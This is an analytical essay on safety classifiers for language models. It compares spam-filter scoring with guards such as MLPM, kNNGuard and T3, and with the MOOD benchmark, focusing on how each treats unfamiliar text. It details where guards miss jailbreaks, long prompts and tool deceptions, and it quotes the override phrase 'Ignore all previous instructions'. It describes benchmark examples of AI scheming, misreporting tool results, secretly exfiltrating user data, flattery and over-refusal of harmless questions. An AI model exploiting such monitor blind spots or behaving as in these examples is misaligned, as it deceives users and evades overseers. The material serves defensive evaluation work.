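A word that has occurred in one email, a spam, would get a value of 1, which is far too confident. Robinson therefore pulls the value towards 0.5 when the word is rare. With the starting settings in the article, a word found in $n_w$ training emails gets

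$$f(w)=\frac{0.5+n_w\,p(w)}{1+n_w}$$

The word from a single spam now gets 0.75, and a word absent from the training emails gets 0.5.

To combine the words, Robinson borrowed a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher had devised for pooling p-values. If $n$ values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then −2 times the sum of their logarithms follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom. Let $Q(t)$ be the probability that a number drawn from that distribution is $t$ or higher. For a message with words $w_1,\dots,w_n$, SpamBayes computes

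$$H=1-Q\!\left(-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln f(w_i)\right),\qquad S=1-Q\!\left(-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\bigl(1-f(w_i)\bigr)\right)$$

Words typical of ham have values of $f$ near 0, which make the first sum large and push $H$ towards 1. Words typical of spam do the same for $S$. (Robinson's article defines both scores the other way up, so that values near 0 are strong evidence.)

### The change of October 2002

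At first the filter combined the two scores into one using $S/(S+H)$, which depends only on the ratio of $S$ to $H$. In October 2002 a contributor, Rob Hooft, proposed $(1+S-H)/2$ instead. Under both formulas, 0 means ham and 1 means spam.

| Message | $H$ | $S$ | $S/(S+H)$ | $(1+S-H)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like ham | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Looks like neither | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
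| Five strongly hammy words, five strongly spammy ones | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A real spam, "BlackIntrepid" | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The first two rows come from Tim Peters, the developer who ran most of these tests. In both, $H$ is 100 times $S$, so the old formula rates the messages as equally certain to be ham. The new formula puts the second message almost exactly midway between ham and spam.

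In a message to the project's mailing list, *chi-squared versus "prob strength"*, Peters (2002) compared the formulas on 20,000 ham and 14,000 spam emails. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average ham score fell from 0.36 to 0.28, and the average spam score rose from 99.92 to 99.94. The number of ham emails scoring below 0.5 rose from 19,401 to 19,492. Odd messages, such as conference announcements and long, chatty spam, scored near 50 more reliably than before.

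The change barely affected accuracy, though. The project measured the cost of errors in notional dollars, and with the best cut-offs the total for 34,000 messages fell from \$27.20 to \$27.00, of which \$20 was for two ham emails that always scored as spam. Results for BlackIntrepid got slightly worse. Peters adopted the new formula because it was at least as good everywhere and gave more sensible answers in extreme cases. A test set drawn from the same two sources as the training set contains few such cases, so a large gain was unlikely.

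The question came back in March 2003, when a contributor named Tony Meyer tried a score based on the logarithm of $H/S$. Peters (2003), in *Perhaps a level header would be useful?*, answered with the example in the table's second row. Meyer's formula gave that message the same score as the first one, 0.513. Peters called it "plain nuts" to be equally sure about both, because the second message's low $H$ meant that it hardly resembled ham at all. Peters did concede in the ratio's favor that ham would be the best guess if the filter had to choose a label for the second message. A filter can therefore use the ratio to pick the better label and the size of $H$ and $S$ to judge whether that label deserves any trust.

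### What low values of both scores mean

A low $H$ and a low $S$ mean that a message contains little evidence either way, which isn't quite the same as low density. Robinson's formula gives an $f$ of 0.5 both to a word absent from the training emails and to a word that occurs in thousands of them, equally often in ham and spam. A message of 100 such words has an $H$ and an $S$ of about 0.0003, whether the words are in an unknown language or are the most common words in English. A density model of ham would give these two messages very different densities.

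An unfamiliar message can also get a confident score. Suppose ten of its words are new to the filter and three have an $f$ of 0.99. Those three words alone give an $H$ of 0.03, an $S$ of 0.97 and a combined score of 0.97, however strange the rest of the message is.

Hooft's formula also fails to separate unfamiliar messages, which look like neither class, from messages that look like both, because it gives 0.5 whenever $H$ and $S$ are equal. Robinson's example of a message that looks like both is a spam that someone forwards to a friend during a conversation about spam. This mattered little for SpamBayes, because its users read the "unsure" messages themselves and could see at a glance what they were. They mostly agreed that those messages were hard to classify.

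A safety filter has more reason to distinguish texts that fit both classes from texts that fit neither. The first kind may need a more careful reading of what the user wants, while the second may need new training examples. The method merges the two cases only in its last step, so a developer could avoid this by setting separate thresholds for $H$ and $S$.

### Each score on its own

Peters (2002), in *RE: chi-combining*, tested whether the filter needed both scores. The test scored each of 6,000 ham and 6,000 spam emails with the combined formula, $S$ alone, and $1-H$ alone.

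| | Combined | $S$ alone | $H$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ham marked as spam | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Spam marked as ham | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Unsure | 40 | 59 | 6 |
| Cost | \$28.00 | \$91.80 | \$25.20 |

Each lost ham costs \$10, each missed spam \$1 and each "unsure" 20 cents. Peters called $S$ alone "a comparative disaster" and was surprised by how well $H$ did. A second trial on different emails gave similar results.

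On these figures, adding the second score, $S$, to $H$ changed the total cost by only a few dollars over 12,000 emails. It prevented four missed spams but left 34 more messages for the user to sort, for a net increase of \$2.80. With the best cut-offs for each method, chosen after the fact, the combined score cost less, at \$4.00 against \$6.60 for $H$ alone.

Even without $S$, the filter relied on spam examples, because $H$ is calculated from $f(w)$, which compares a word's frequency in spam with its frequency in ham. The test therefore doesn't show that a filter can do without unsafe examples. The ham was also unusually uniform, since it came from a discussion group for Python programmers, and messages about Python are a much narrower category than harmless requests to an AI system. The test suggests that once a filter has one good comparison of the classes, a second score adds little to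 its accuracy on familiar text. Any benefit has to come from unfamiliar text, which Peters's collections were not designed to contain.

### Guards that compare distances

Several recent guards resemble two-density filters because they measure how close a prompt is to safe and to unsafe examples, but they then keep only the comparison between the two measurements. How each guard makes that comparison determines what happens to a prompt that is far from both sets.

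**Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM)** comes from Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*. It reads the activations of the language model that is about to answer, taken at the last token of the prompt. In each layer, the developers compute the average activations for safe prompts and for harmful ones, plus one covariance matrix for both classes. With $d_s$ and $d_u$ as the Mahalanobis distances from a new prompt to the safe and unsafe averages, the standard formula for such a pair of Gaussians, if the classes are equally common, is

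$$P(\text{unsafe})=\frac{e^{-d_u^2/2}}{e^{-d_s^2/2}+e^{-d_u^2/2}}$$

A weighted sum of these probabilities over a few informative layers gives the final score.

Only the difference between the squared distances affects the label, as Lee and colleagues showed for Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix. To save memory, the guard stores only the few numbers needed to compute this difference, so it can't compute either distance. A prompt far from both classes therefore gets the label of the nearer one, usually with high confidence.

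MLPM is a very good classifier. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe. Over eight safety benchmarks, MLPM averaged 90.2 with the language model OLMo 2, compared with 88.9 for WildGuard, the best dedicated guard model they tested. With only 1,000 training examples, MLPM still reached 87.1. Fitting Gaussians helped even though the guard discards the distances. On a single layer of OLMo 2, the Gaussians averaged 89.4, while logistic regression, which learns the boundary between the classes directly, averaged 86.8.

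Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested MLPM "out of distribution", training it on one safety dataset and testing it on others. One test set, HarmBench, has 239 prompts, all harmful, so recall can be calculated directly from F1. Using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, MLPM caught 237 of them after training on WildGuardMix, which includes many jailbreaks, and 148 after training on ToxicChat, which consists of real questions to a chatbot. Every test prompt still had to be either safe or unsafe, so these experiments measure how well the boundary carries over to new data, not whether the guard can recognise a prompt that fits neither class.

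On harmless prompts, ignoring distance can be an advantage. Chrabąszcz and colleagues collected about 7,000 ordinary prompts, including maths problems, coding tasks and exam questions, many of which are probably unlike anything in WildGuardMix. With the Llama model, MLPM passed all 2,744 exam questions and all 1,319 maths problems. A rule that flags unfamiliar text might well have stopped many of them. But with a version of Llama retrained on the outputs of DeepSeek's models, MLPM flagged 51% of the same exam questions, while still passing all the maths problems. One plausible explanation is that the exam questions lay far from both classes in both models, and many of them fell on the other side of the boundary in the retrained one.

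*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) compares a prompt with its nearest neighbours in a small bank of labelled examples, and is designed to need no training. Mindgard, the AI security company that developed it with Lancaster University, recommends using 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts, which take about eight seconds to process (Mindgard, *kNNGuard*, 2026). Users can change the policy by changing the examples.

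Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out the scoring in detail. In each of nine layers of a language model, the guard finds the 13 bank examples closest to the new prompt. Each neighbour $i$ votes with a weight of $1/d_i$, where $d_i$ is its distance and $y_i$ is 1 for an unsafe example and 0 for a safe one:

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_i y_i/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}$$

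If every distance triples, the score stays the same because the factor cancels. Suppose nine of the 13 neighbours are unsafe and all 13 are equally distant. The score is 9/13, or 0.69, whether they are close by or as far away as the measure allows. A prompt far from both classes therefore gets the label that predominates among its nearest examples. If all 13 have the same label, the score is 0 or 1, the most confident values possible.

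kNNGuard also uses that confidence to choose between two scores. It computes the second in the same way from ordinary text embeddings and checks which is further from 0.5. If the gap in confidence exceeds 0.1, it uses only the more confident score. A unanimous vote by 13 distant neighbours can therefore override a nearly even vote by 13 close ones.

kNNGuard works well on the kinds of prompts in its bank. Mindgard reports an average F1 of 87.4 across six areas, including coding, medicine and jailbreaks, compared with 82.7 for a fine-tuned guard from Nvidia. Mindgard warns, however, that the guards were not all tested on the same areas. kNNGuard's F1 was above 99 in the two coding areas but lower on security and safety prompts.

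Ronchetti's audit shows that the activation score can fail when inputs differ from the examples in the bank. In one test, the guard had to judge whether a passage supported an answer, using a bank of texts no longer than 256 tokens. With a Qwen model, the score's AUROC was 0.995 on short texts but 0.598, not far above chance, on texts of more than 1,000 tokens. The average distance to the 13 nearest examples rose from 0.71 for the short texts to 0.87 for the long ones. The activations therefore contained evidence that the long texts were unfamiliar, but the division in the score's formula removed it. These averages don't show whether a distance threshold would have caught most of the long texts, because that depends on how much the distances for short and long texts overlap.

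On harmful prompts, the same score's average AUROC over two models fell less, from 0.74 to 0.55. Adding a separate bank of long examples raised it to 0.72, and scoring each long prompt in sections raised it to 0.83. These fixes made long texts familiar, but a developer can apply them only after noticing that long texts are a problem.

**Differences between similarities** give unfamiliar text a weak score instead of a confident one, but the text still passes as harmless text would. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), a system that directs requests to different language models, includes a jailbreak detector that compares each message with a list of known attacks, such as "Ignore all previous instructions", and a list of everyday requests, such as a question about the weather. The detector scores each message by how much closer it is to the attacks than to the everyday requests, then flags the conversation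 if its highest score is above a threshold such as 0.10. If the score is one similarity minus the other, a message unlike both lists might have similarities of 0.12 to the attacks and 0.08 to the everyday requests. The difference is 0.04, so the message passes. The system can also run an ordinary classifier, which may catch some of what this rule lets through.

Image researchers have tried adding distance back to the comparison. *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Park, 2023) scales a classifier's confidence by how similar an input is to its nearest training examples, so confidence is lower for inputs far from all training examples. kNNGuard already computes the distances needed for such a correction, so adding one would take little extra computation.

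## Modelling safe text alone

A filter can also learn from safe text alone and flag whatever doesn't resemble typical safe use. *Trust The Typical*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, argues for this design and tests a system called T3.

### The case against unsafe examples

The main argument for modelling safe text alone is that nobody can list all harms in advance. The developer has to anticipate every kind of harmful prompt, because an attacker needs only one kind that the training examples leave out. The T3 paper describes this as a cat-and-mouse game that favours the attacker. However, a developer does know what a product is for and can collect examples of that use.

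A model of known harms also becomes outdated. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Retraining largely fixed this, however. Piet and colleagues had the detector label each week's new prompts and then retrained it on those labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, and it worked as well as having people label everything. Retraining this way was effective because the jailbreaks changed gradually. For completely new attacks, they built a second detector, which combines a suspicious prompt's wording with several known harmful questions and checks whether the model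 answers them. It caught some computer-generated attacks that were absent from the training data.

Ageing is therefore at least as good a reason to retrain as to give up unsafe examples. Harmless requests change too, as Piet and colleagues point out, so a model of safe text also ages. An outdated model of safe text makes a different kind of error, flagging new harmless uses of AI systems.

Training on harms can also make a system overreact to particular words. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that Meta's chat model Llama 2, with its original instructions, flatly refused 38% of 250 harmless questions, a set that included "Where can I buy a can of coke?" These refusals came from the chat model itself, but a guard can make the same mistake. A detector trained only on safe text doesn't learn to treat particular words as alarming, although it will flag harmless prompts that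 are unusual.

The approach also requires harmful text to look different from safe text. T3's developers argue that safe prompts occupy a fairly compact region of embedding space, and that attacks must depart from normal language to work. This is plausible for ciphers and gibberish, but much less so for a request to kill someone, which anyone can write in ordinary English.

### How T3 scores a text

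T3 adapts a method for images that Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024), in *Forte*, developed to detect unfamiliar and computer-generated pictures. The text version works as follows:

1. Collect about 40,000 safe prompts. T3's come from public sets of instructions for training assistants, including Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant.
2. Turn each prompt into three embeddings with three different encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2), and scale each embedding to length 1. An oddity that one encoder misses may show up in another.
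3. Split the prompts at random into two halves. One half is the reference set, and the other stands in for incoming texts.
4. Compute four features for each stand-in text under each encoder, which gives 12 numbers per text.
5. Fit a model to those sets of 12 numbers. One version of T3 uses a Gaussian mixture, which adds together up to 64 Gaussian clouds. The other uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the training points.
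6. Compute the same 12 numbers for each new text, and flag it if the model finds them unusual.

The features all depend on nearest neighbours. Each of the $m$ reference texts is the centre of a ball whose radius is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. The new text is also the centre of a ball, whose radius is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other new texts.

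| Feature | Value for a new text |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the text lies inside any reference ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | Number of reference balls that contain the text, divided by $km$ |
| Recall | Share of reference texts inside the new text's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if the new text's own ball contains any reference text, otherwise 0 |

("Recall" here has nothing to do with the share of unsafe texts that a filter flags.)

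Suppose embeddings are single numbers, $k$ is 1, and the reference texts are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each reference ball has a radius of 1. A new text at 1.4 is inside the balls around 1 and 2, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/4. A new text at 8 is outside every reference ball, so both features are 0.

The remaining two features of the text at 8, recall and coverage, depend on the other new texts. If the nearest of these is at 8.5, the ball around 8 has a radius of 0.5 and contains no reference text, so both features are 0. If the nearest is at 2.9, the radius is 5.1 and the ball contains the reference text at 3. Recall is then 1/4 and coverage is 1, which makes the text at 8 look fairly ordinary.

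Recall and coverage cannot detect a single strange text, which is a serious limitation for a filter that faces a lone attacker. If one strange text arrives among safe ones, the reference texts and the other new texts are two samples of the same kind of text. When you rank them all by their distance from the strange text, any ordering of the two samples is equally likely, however strange the text is. Recall and coverage depend only on that ordering, so they contain no information about the strange text. They help only when many unusual texts arrive and lie close to one another.

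T3's benchmarks supply harmful texts in that way, often by the thousand. When T3's developers removed recall and coverage, the error rate on four test sets rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. The higher rates probably better indicate how T3 would perform against isolated attacks. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that recall and coverage make the method a test of two samples against each other, but say this is usually not a problem in production.

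### What the theorems promise

T3's theorems describe averages over many texts. If the $n$ new texts come from the same distribution as the $m$ reference texts, the average recall is $k/n$, the average density is $1/m$, and precision approaches 1 as the reference set grows. If instead a share $\alpha$ of the new texts lies where safe text never occurs, average precision approaches $1-\alpha$.

The harder case is when new and safe texts occur in all the same places, but with different frequencies. As both samples grow with $m/n$ approaching $\lambda$, average coverage approaches

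$$1-\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\lambda k\,r(y)}\right],\qquad r(y)=\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(y)}{p_{\text{new}}(y)}$$

where the average is over new texts $y$. This is highest when the two distributions match, so a drop in coverage shows that they differ. The formula contains a density ratio, although T3 never sees a labelled unsafe example. The incoming texts supply the second density.

The drop in coverage can be small. Let $\lambda$ and $k$ be 1, and suppose that $r$ is 0.5 for half of the new texts and 1.5 for the other half. Average coverage is then 59%, compared with 63% for safe texts. With enough texts, this difference shows that something has changed. But coverage for a single text is either 0 or 1, so the difference provides almost no information about that text.

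The theorems also don't depend on whether the text is harmful, so they would apply to a batch of dinner recipes in Swahili as well as to a batch of bomb recipes. They don't limit false alarms either; that would require a separate calibration step like the one in the two-density procedure.

Batch size matters because average recall is $k/n$. T3's developers built the system into vLLM, software for running language models, where it checks about 32 responses at once as the model writes them and adds at most 6% to the running time. Going from a batch of 20,000 safe texts to a batch of 32 multiplies average recall by 625, so a developer should fit the model with batches of the size it will score in use.

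### Results against guards and older detectors

*Trust The Typical* reports FPR at 95% recall, which is a share of safe prompts, but the published numbers look like shares of harmful ones. One test with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts gave a rate of 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. Another, with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts, gave 22.17%, which matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500. The figures are therefore most likely miss rates, the share of harmful texts that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of safe ones. This is also the usual convention in OOD research.

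The table gives these rates for both versions of T3, for the guard model DuoGuard, and for the best of the other methods.

| Harmful texts | T3, mixture | T3, SVM | DuoGuard | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.5% | 2.0% | 75.2% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments | 20.8% | 17.2% | 67.4% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | 15.8% | 17.3% | 93.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
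| HarmBench | 67.0% | 58.5% | 95.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) |
| BeaverTails | 78.5% | 87.6% | 80.6% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |
| XSTest | 81.4% | 87.6% | 78.1% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

T3 did much better than every baseline on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts. Its developers compare its 2.0% with DuoGuard's 75.2% and describe this as a 37-fold improvement on the best baseline, but the best baseline was Perspective API, Google's service for scoring toxic comments, and the improvement on that was 26-fold. T3 also easily beat the baselines on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. On BeaverTails and XSTest, T3 and all the other methods miss most of the harmful prompts. AUROC separates the methods better on these two datasets. On XSTest, T3 scored 0.68 and 0.58, while DuoGuard scored 0.84.

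Some of the guards' results partly reflect how T3's developers scored them. They converted Llama Guard's verdicts into a few fixed scores, such as 0.9 for "safe", and a threshold can't separate texts with the same score. This gave Llama Guard 3 a rate of 100% on every harmful collection in the table. Using the model's own probabilities instead brought the rate down to 70% on OffensEval and 36% on HarmBench.

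OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that AI systems tend to refuse, along with some toxic ones. T3's rates were 22.2% and 25.2%, compared with 43.5% for DuoGuard and 14.8% for Llama Guard 3. The paper presents this as evidence that T3 reduces unnecessary refusals. But if the figures are miss rates, the threshold lets through 95% of the harmless prompts for every method, so the comparison measures how many toxic prompts pass. T3's developers had also refitted it on 3,500 of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. It is still unknown how often T3 would flag such prompts after training on ordinary instructions, which is what a new user would want to know.

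T3 performed well across languages and specialist fields. On toxic prompts, the SVM version had an AUROC of about 0.98 in each of 14 languages, while DuoGuard's ranged from 0.83 in Russian to 0.99 in French. On policy violations in five fields, T3's miss rate was below 1% for human resources and about 1% for computer code, but 12% to 15% for social media. T3 also needs little data, reaching an AUROC of roughly 0.90 with 1,000 safe prompts.

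The older OOD methods did badly, often worse than chance. The T3 paper adapted nine of them from image recognition and fitted them to the same safe text. On AdvBench, BeaverTails and XSTest, seven of the nine had an AUROC below 0.5. Plain Mahalanobis distance, which the paper tested separately, scored 0.27, 0.25 and 0.23 respectively. A score of 0.23 means that in 77% of pairs of one harmful and one safe prompt, the harmful prompt looked more typical of safe text.

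T3's developers treat this as a weakness of the older methods. It is also evidence against the premise that harmful prompts lie outside the safe region. A short question in plain English, even if it asks for something harmful, may well be nearer the centre of the safe data than a long coding task. T3 addresses this in two ways. It models what the features of safe texts usually look like, so it can flag a text that is unusually central as well as one that is remote. It can also use recall and coverage to detect a cluster of similar prompts in the middle of the safe region.

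### Harm, or source and style?

In nearly all of these tests, the harmful and safe texts came from different sources. The OffensEval comparison, for example, set offensive social media posts against instructions written for an AI assistant. A detector that flagged every social media post, including harmless ones, would do about as well as T3. OffensEval also contains inoffensive posts, so it would be easy to test whether T3 can distinguish them from the offensive ones.

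Forte can distinguish data by source. Ganguly and colleagues tried it on MRI scans from two research projects, and one version separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0 on all three comparisons. They attribute this to "batch effects", which are differences in how each project made its scans. This sensitivity is useful to a hospital that wants to know whether a model suits its scanner, but in a safety filter it could be mistaken for an ability to detect harm.

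The language and specialist results have the same problem. If T3 flagged all text about human resources, it would catch every violation in that field. The results don't include a comparison with harmless text about human resources or in Hindi, so T3 could be making the same mistake as Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, which flagged harmless conversations because they were in Swahili.

In tests on WildGuardMix, T3's developers counted harmless prompts as harmful if they were written in the style of an attack, which rewards a detector for flagging style.

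XSTest offers fewer clues of this kind. Röttger and colleagues wrote each prompt as a one-sentence English question and made the unsafe ones by changing as little as possible in the safe ones, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". They also deliberately varied the words and grammar, which makes the prompts less likely to cluster. T3's AUROC fell from 0.99 on OffensEval to between 0.58 and 0.68 on XSTest, which suggests that much of its accuracy elsewhere comes from source, style and repetition. Even here, T3's safe texts came from the instruction collections rather than XSTest's 250 matching safe questions, so telling "process" from "person" might be harder still.

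T3 did well on AdvBench, an apparent counterexample because it consists of short, plain instructions. AdvBench also contains many near-copies of the same few requests, and recall and coverage work best on such repetitive data.

T3's developers offer a better counterexample in HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions, such as "I am studying chemistry, explain this reaction". T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on 46 of these prompts. The developers suggest that harmful intent leaves unusual patterns in the wording. That could be true, but the same method produced all 46 prompts, so T3 may have detected the method's style rather than the intent. Questions from real chemistry students would have been a good control.

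Performance also depends heavily on the choice of safe text. In an illustration that used only Alpaca as the safe text, Mahalanobis distance separated it from toxic text with an AUROC of 0.94. With the mixed safe collection, the same kind of score reached only 0.62 to 0.73 on the six toxicity benchmarks. Alpaca is probably more uniform than the mixed collection, which makes text from other sources easier to detect.

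### The failure on HH-RLHF

In one experiment, the safe and harmful text both came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people compared pairs of AI responses and chose the better one. T3's developers treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method they tried scored about 0.5, no better than chance.

T3's developers blame the safe examples. Some chosen responses contain toxic material, such as lists of swear words, and the embeddings of chosen and rejected responses had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. A model fitted to such "safe" text treats toxic text as typical. On this account, T3 works when the safe examples are well chosen. The developers add that supervised guards also depend on their training data.

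The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. People reject responses for being dull or mistaken as well as harmful, so even a perfect detector of harm would score well below 1 on these labels. The experiment therefore can't show how T3 would do on clean labels from a single source. It is also somewhat at odds with the rest of the paper, whose appendix lists HH-RLHF as one of four sources for the 40,000 safe prompts in the main tests. If a quarter of the training data came from HH-RLHF, T3 still did very well on OffensEval, where the harmful texts came from a different source.

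Curating the safe text is also difficult. Removing toxic text from a large collection in practice requires a policy defining what counts as toxic, and probably a classifier trained on unsafe examples to find it. A safe-only detector can therefore depend on harmful examples during curation even if it is not trained on them.

### Known harms and new ones

As the Gaussian example showed, a safe-only detector doesn't separate known harms from text that fits neither class. A filter that blocks both doesn't need that distinction, and its developer doesn't have to collect unsafe examples. The distinction matters when known harms call for a different response, such as offering a helpline to someone who writes about suicide. A developer could run an ordinary guard on the rejected texts to pick out the known harms, but that guard would need unsafe examples.

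## Adding one novelty detector to a safety classifier

A developer can keep an ordinary safety classifier for known harms and add an OOD detector for unfamiliar text. The developer trains the classifier on the unsafe examples and doesn't need to fit a density model to them. Feng and colleagues argue for this design and tested it on MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark they released in May 2026.

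### What MOOD tests

MOOD's training set leaves out seven kinds of failure, so that they are unfamiliar to the guard when it is tested on them:

- **Jailbreaks**, such as a harmful request written in a simple cipher.
- **Controlling**, where the AI nudges users into behaviour that will hurt them, for instance by telling someone without a receipt to lie and make a scene in the shop.
- **Extreme flattery**, such as lavish praise for a question about spark plugs.
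- **Scheming**, where the AI's written reasoning reveals a hidden aim, such as getting an angry driver to walk beside a busy road.
- **Insecure code**, such as a web app that pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command.
- **Missing tools**, where the AI misreports what a software tool did. In one example it announces a new playlist after the tool has returned an error.
- **Hidden tool calls**, where the AI secretly uses a tool, for instance emailing out the user's data while checking whether 17 is prime.

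Feng and colleagues had a language model compare each dataset with a written description of each failure. At least 92.8% of every test set matched its description, while at most 7.8% of the guard's training data matched any one description. The 7.8% was for controlling, the failure the guard caught most often. The team attributes most such matches to mistakes by the judging model. Conversation length and reading difficulty overlapped heavily between the training and test data, so a detector couldn't succeed just by flagging long or complicated text.

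### The combined score

The team fitted two novelty detectors, both to safe conversations only. One is a Gaussian fitted to the guard's own activations at the last token, which gives a Mahalanobis distance. The other is a language model trained further on the safe conversations, which gives a perplexity. The filter adds the novelty score to the guard's score:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

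The weight $\lambda$ is necessary because Mahalanobis distances typically ran from 50 to 100, while the guard's raw scores were much smaller. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 5, a conversation with a guard score of −3 and a distance of 60 has a combined score of 3 and passes. If the distance were 100 instead, the combined score would be 7 and the filter would flag the conversation.

Feng and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar harms, with the threshold always set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. They used no unfamiliar data to make this choice, so the seven test sets remain a fair test.

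### How much the detectors helped

The table gives recall at a 1% FPR for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters.

| Kind of failure | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
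| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues present the published average as recall on unfamiliar failures, but it can be reproduced only by including the familiar harms too. Leaving those out lowers every figure by about seven points and raises the gain from using both detectors from 6.9 points to 7.9.

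The detectors helped a lot with jailbreaks and scheming, but the filter still missed at least nine in ten of the tool deceptions and nearly all the insecure code. One weakness of perplexity is that it averages over the whole conversation, so a short deception raises it only a little. A 500-token conversation with an average surprise of 2 nats per token has a perplexity of 7.4. If ten tokens that misreport a tool's result have a surprise of 8 nats each, the perplexity rises only to 8.3. Flattery spreads through the whole response, so it raises the average much more.

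It isn't clear that perplexity adds anything once the Mahalanobis detector is in place. On the *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, in entries dated 18 May 2026, the order is reversed, with 46.7% for the guard plus Mahalanobis distance and 46.5% for the guard plus both detectors. The main reason is that recall on missing tools is 17.4% there instead of 2.7%. (These averages also include the familiar harms.)

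The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept. In the published averages, the Mahalanobis detector added 1.2 points at a false positive rate of 0.5% and 12.2 points at 2%.

Feng and colleagues also trained five guards and used the highest of their scores. This took about five times as much compute as a single guard and did slightly worse. The guards made nearly the same mistakes, so their disagreements were little help in detecting unfamiliar text.

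### Larger guards and broader training

Feng and colleagues report that OOD detection raised recall more than making the guard about 20 times larger. A guard built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and run with both detectors averaged 29.9% recall on the seven unfamiliar kinds, compared with 28.5% for a 32-billion-parameter guard alone. The whole difference comes from scheming, where the small guard had higher recall than the large one even without detectors (35.8% versus 24.8%). On the other six kinds, the large guard averaged 29.1% and the small one with detectors averaged 27.6%.

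The result doesn't hold for the Gemma guards. A 2-billion-parameter guard with both detectors averaged 27.4%, below the 31.3% for the 9-billion-parameter guard alone. At 27 billion parameters, adding both detectors raised the average by only 0.4 points. The rule for choosing $\lambda$ may have produced a tiny weight, since recall barely changed on any test set. But a Mahalanobis detector reuses activations that the guard has already computed, so even a modest gain requires little extra computation.

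Another remedy is to train the guard on more kinds of harm. For each of the seven failures, the team trained a Gemma 2 9B guard on the other six as well as the original data. They conclude that variety helps with some failures and not others, so developers shouldn't rely on it alone. That is fair, but broader training still did better on average than the detectors, with 51.8% recall on the held-out failure against 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors. Some of this gain comes from the similarity between the two kinds of tool deception. Without those two, broader training averages 58.3% and the detectors 54.3%, and broader training is ahead only because it raised recall on scheming to 81.6%. The detectors did better on jailbreaks, with 70.0% recall against 61.2%, and a developer can use both methods.

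### The detector's dependence on the guard

The Mahalanobis detector isn't fitted to unsafe examples, but it still depends on them indirectly. It worked well only on activations from the trained guard, which had learned from unsafe examples which features matter. When Feng and colleagues instead used last-token activations from the base model, before guard training, the seven-failure average was 32.1%, less than one percentage point above the guard alone. Yang and colleagues go further and train their guard to separate unusual prompts from ordinary ones.

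Other research also finds that this kind of detector depends heavily on the representation. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz) compared many pretrained vision models and found that the method's accuracy varied widely with the pretraining data and later fine-tuning. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tried many detectors on the internal features of language models trained to behave oddly in certain situations. Some detectors did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

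### The Swahili test

The two detectors behaved very differently on the harmless Swahili conversations described earlier, with the threshold again set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Filter | Harmless Swahili flagged | Average recall on the seven failures |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% | 36.3% |
| With Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 38.1% |
| With both | 97.8% | 39.2% |

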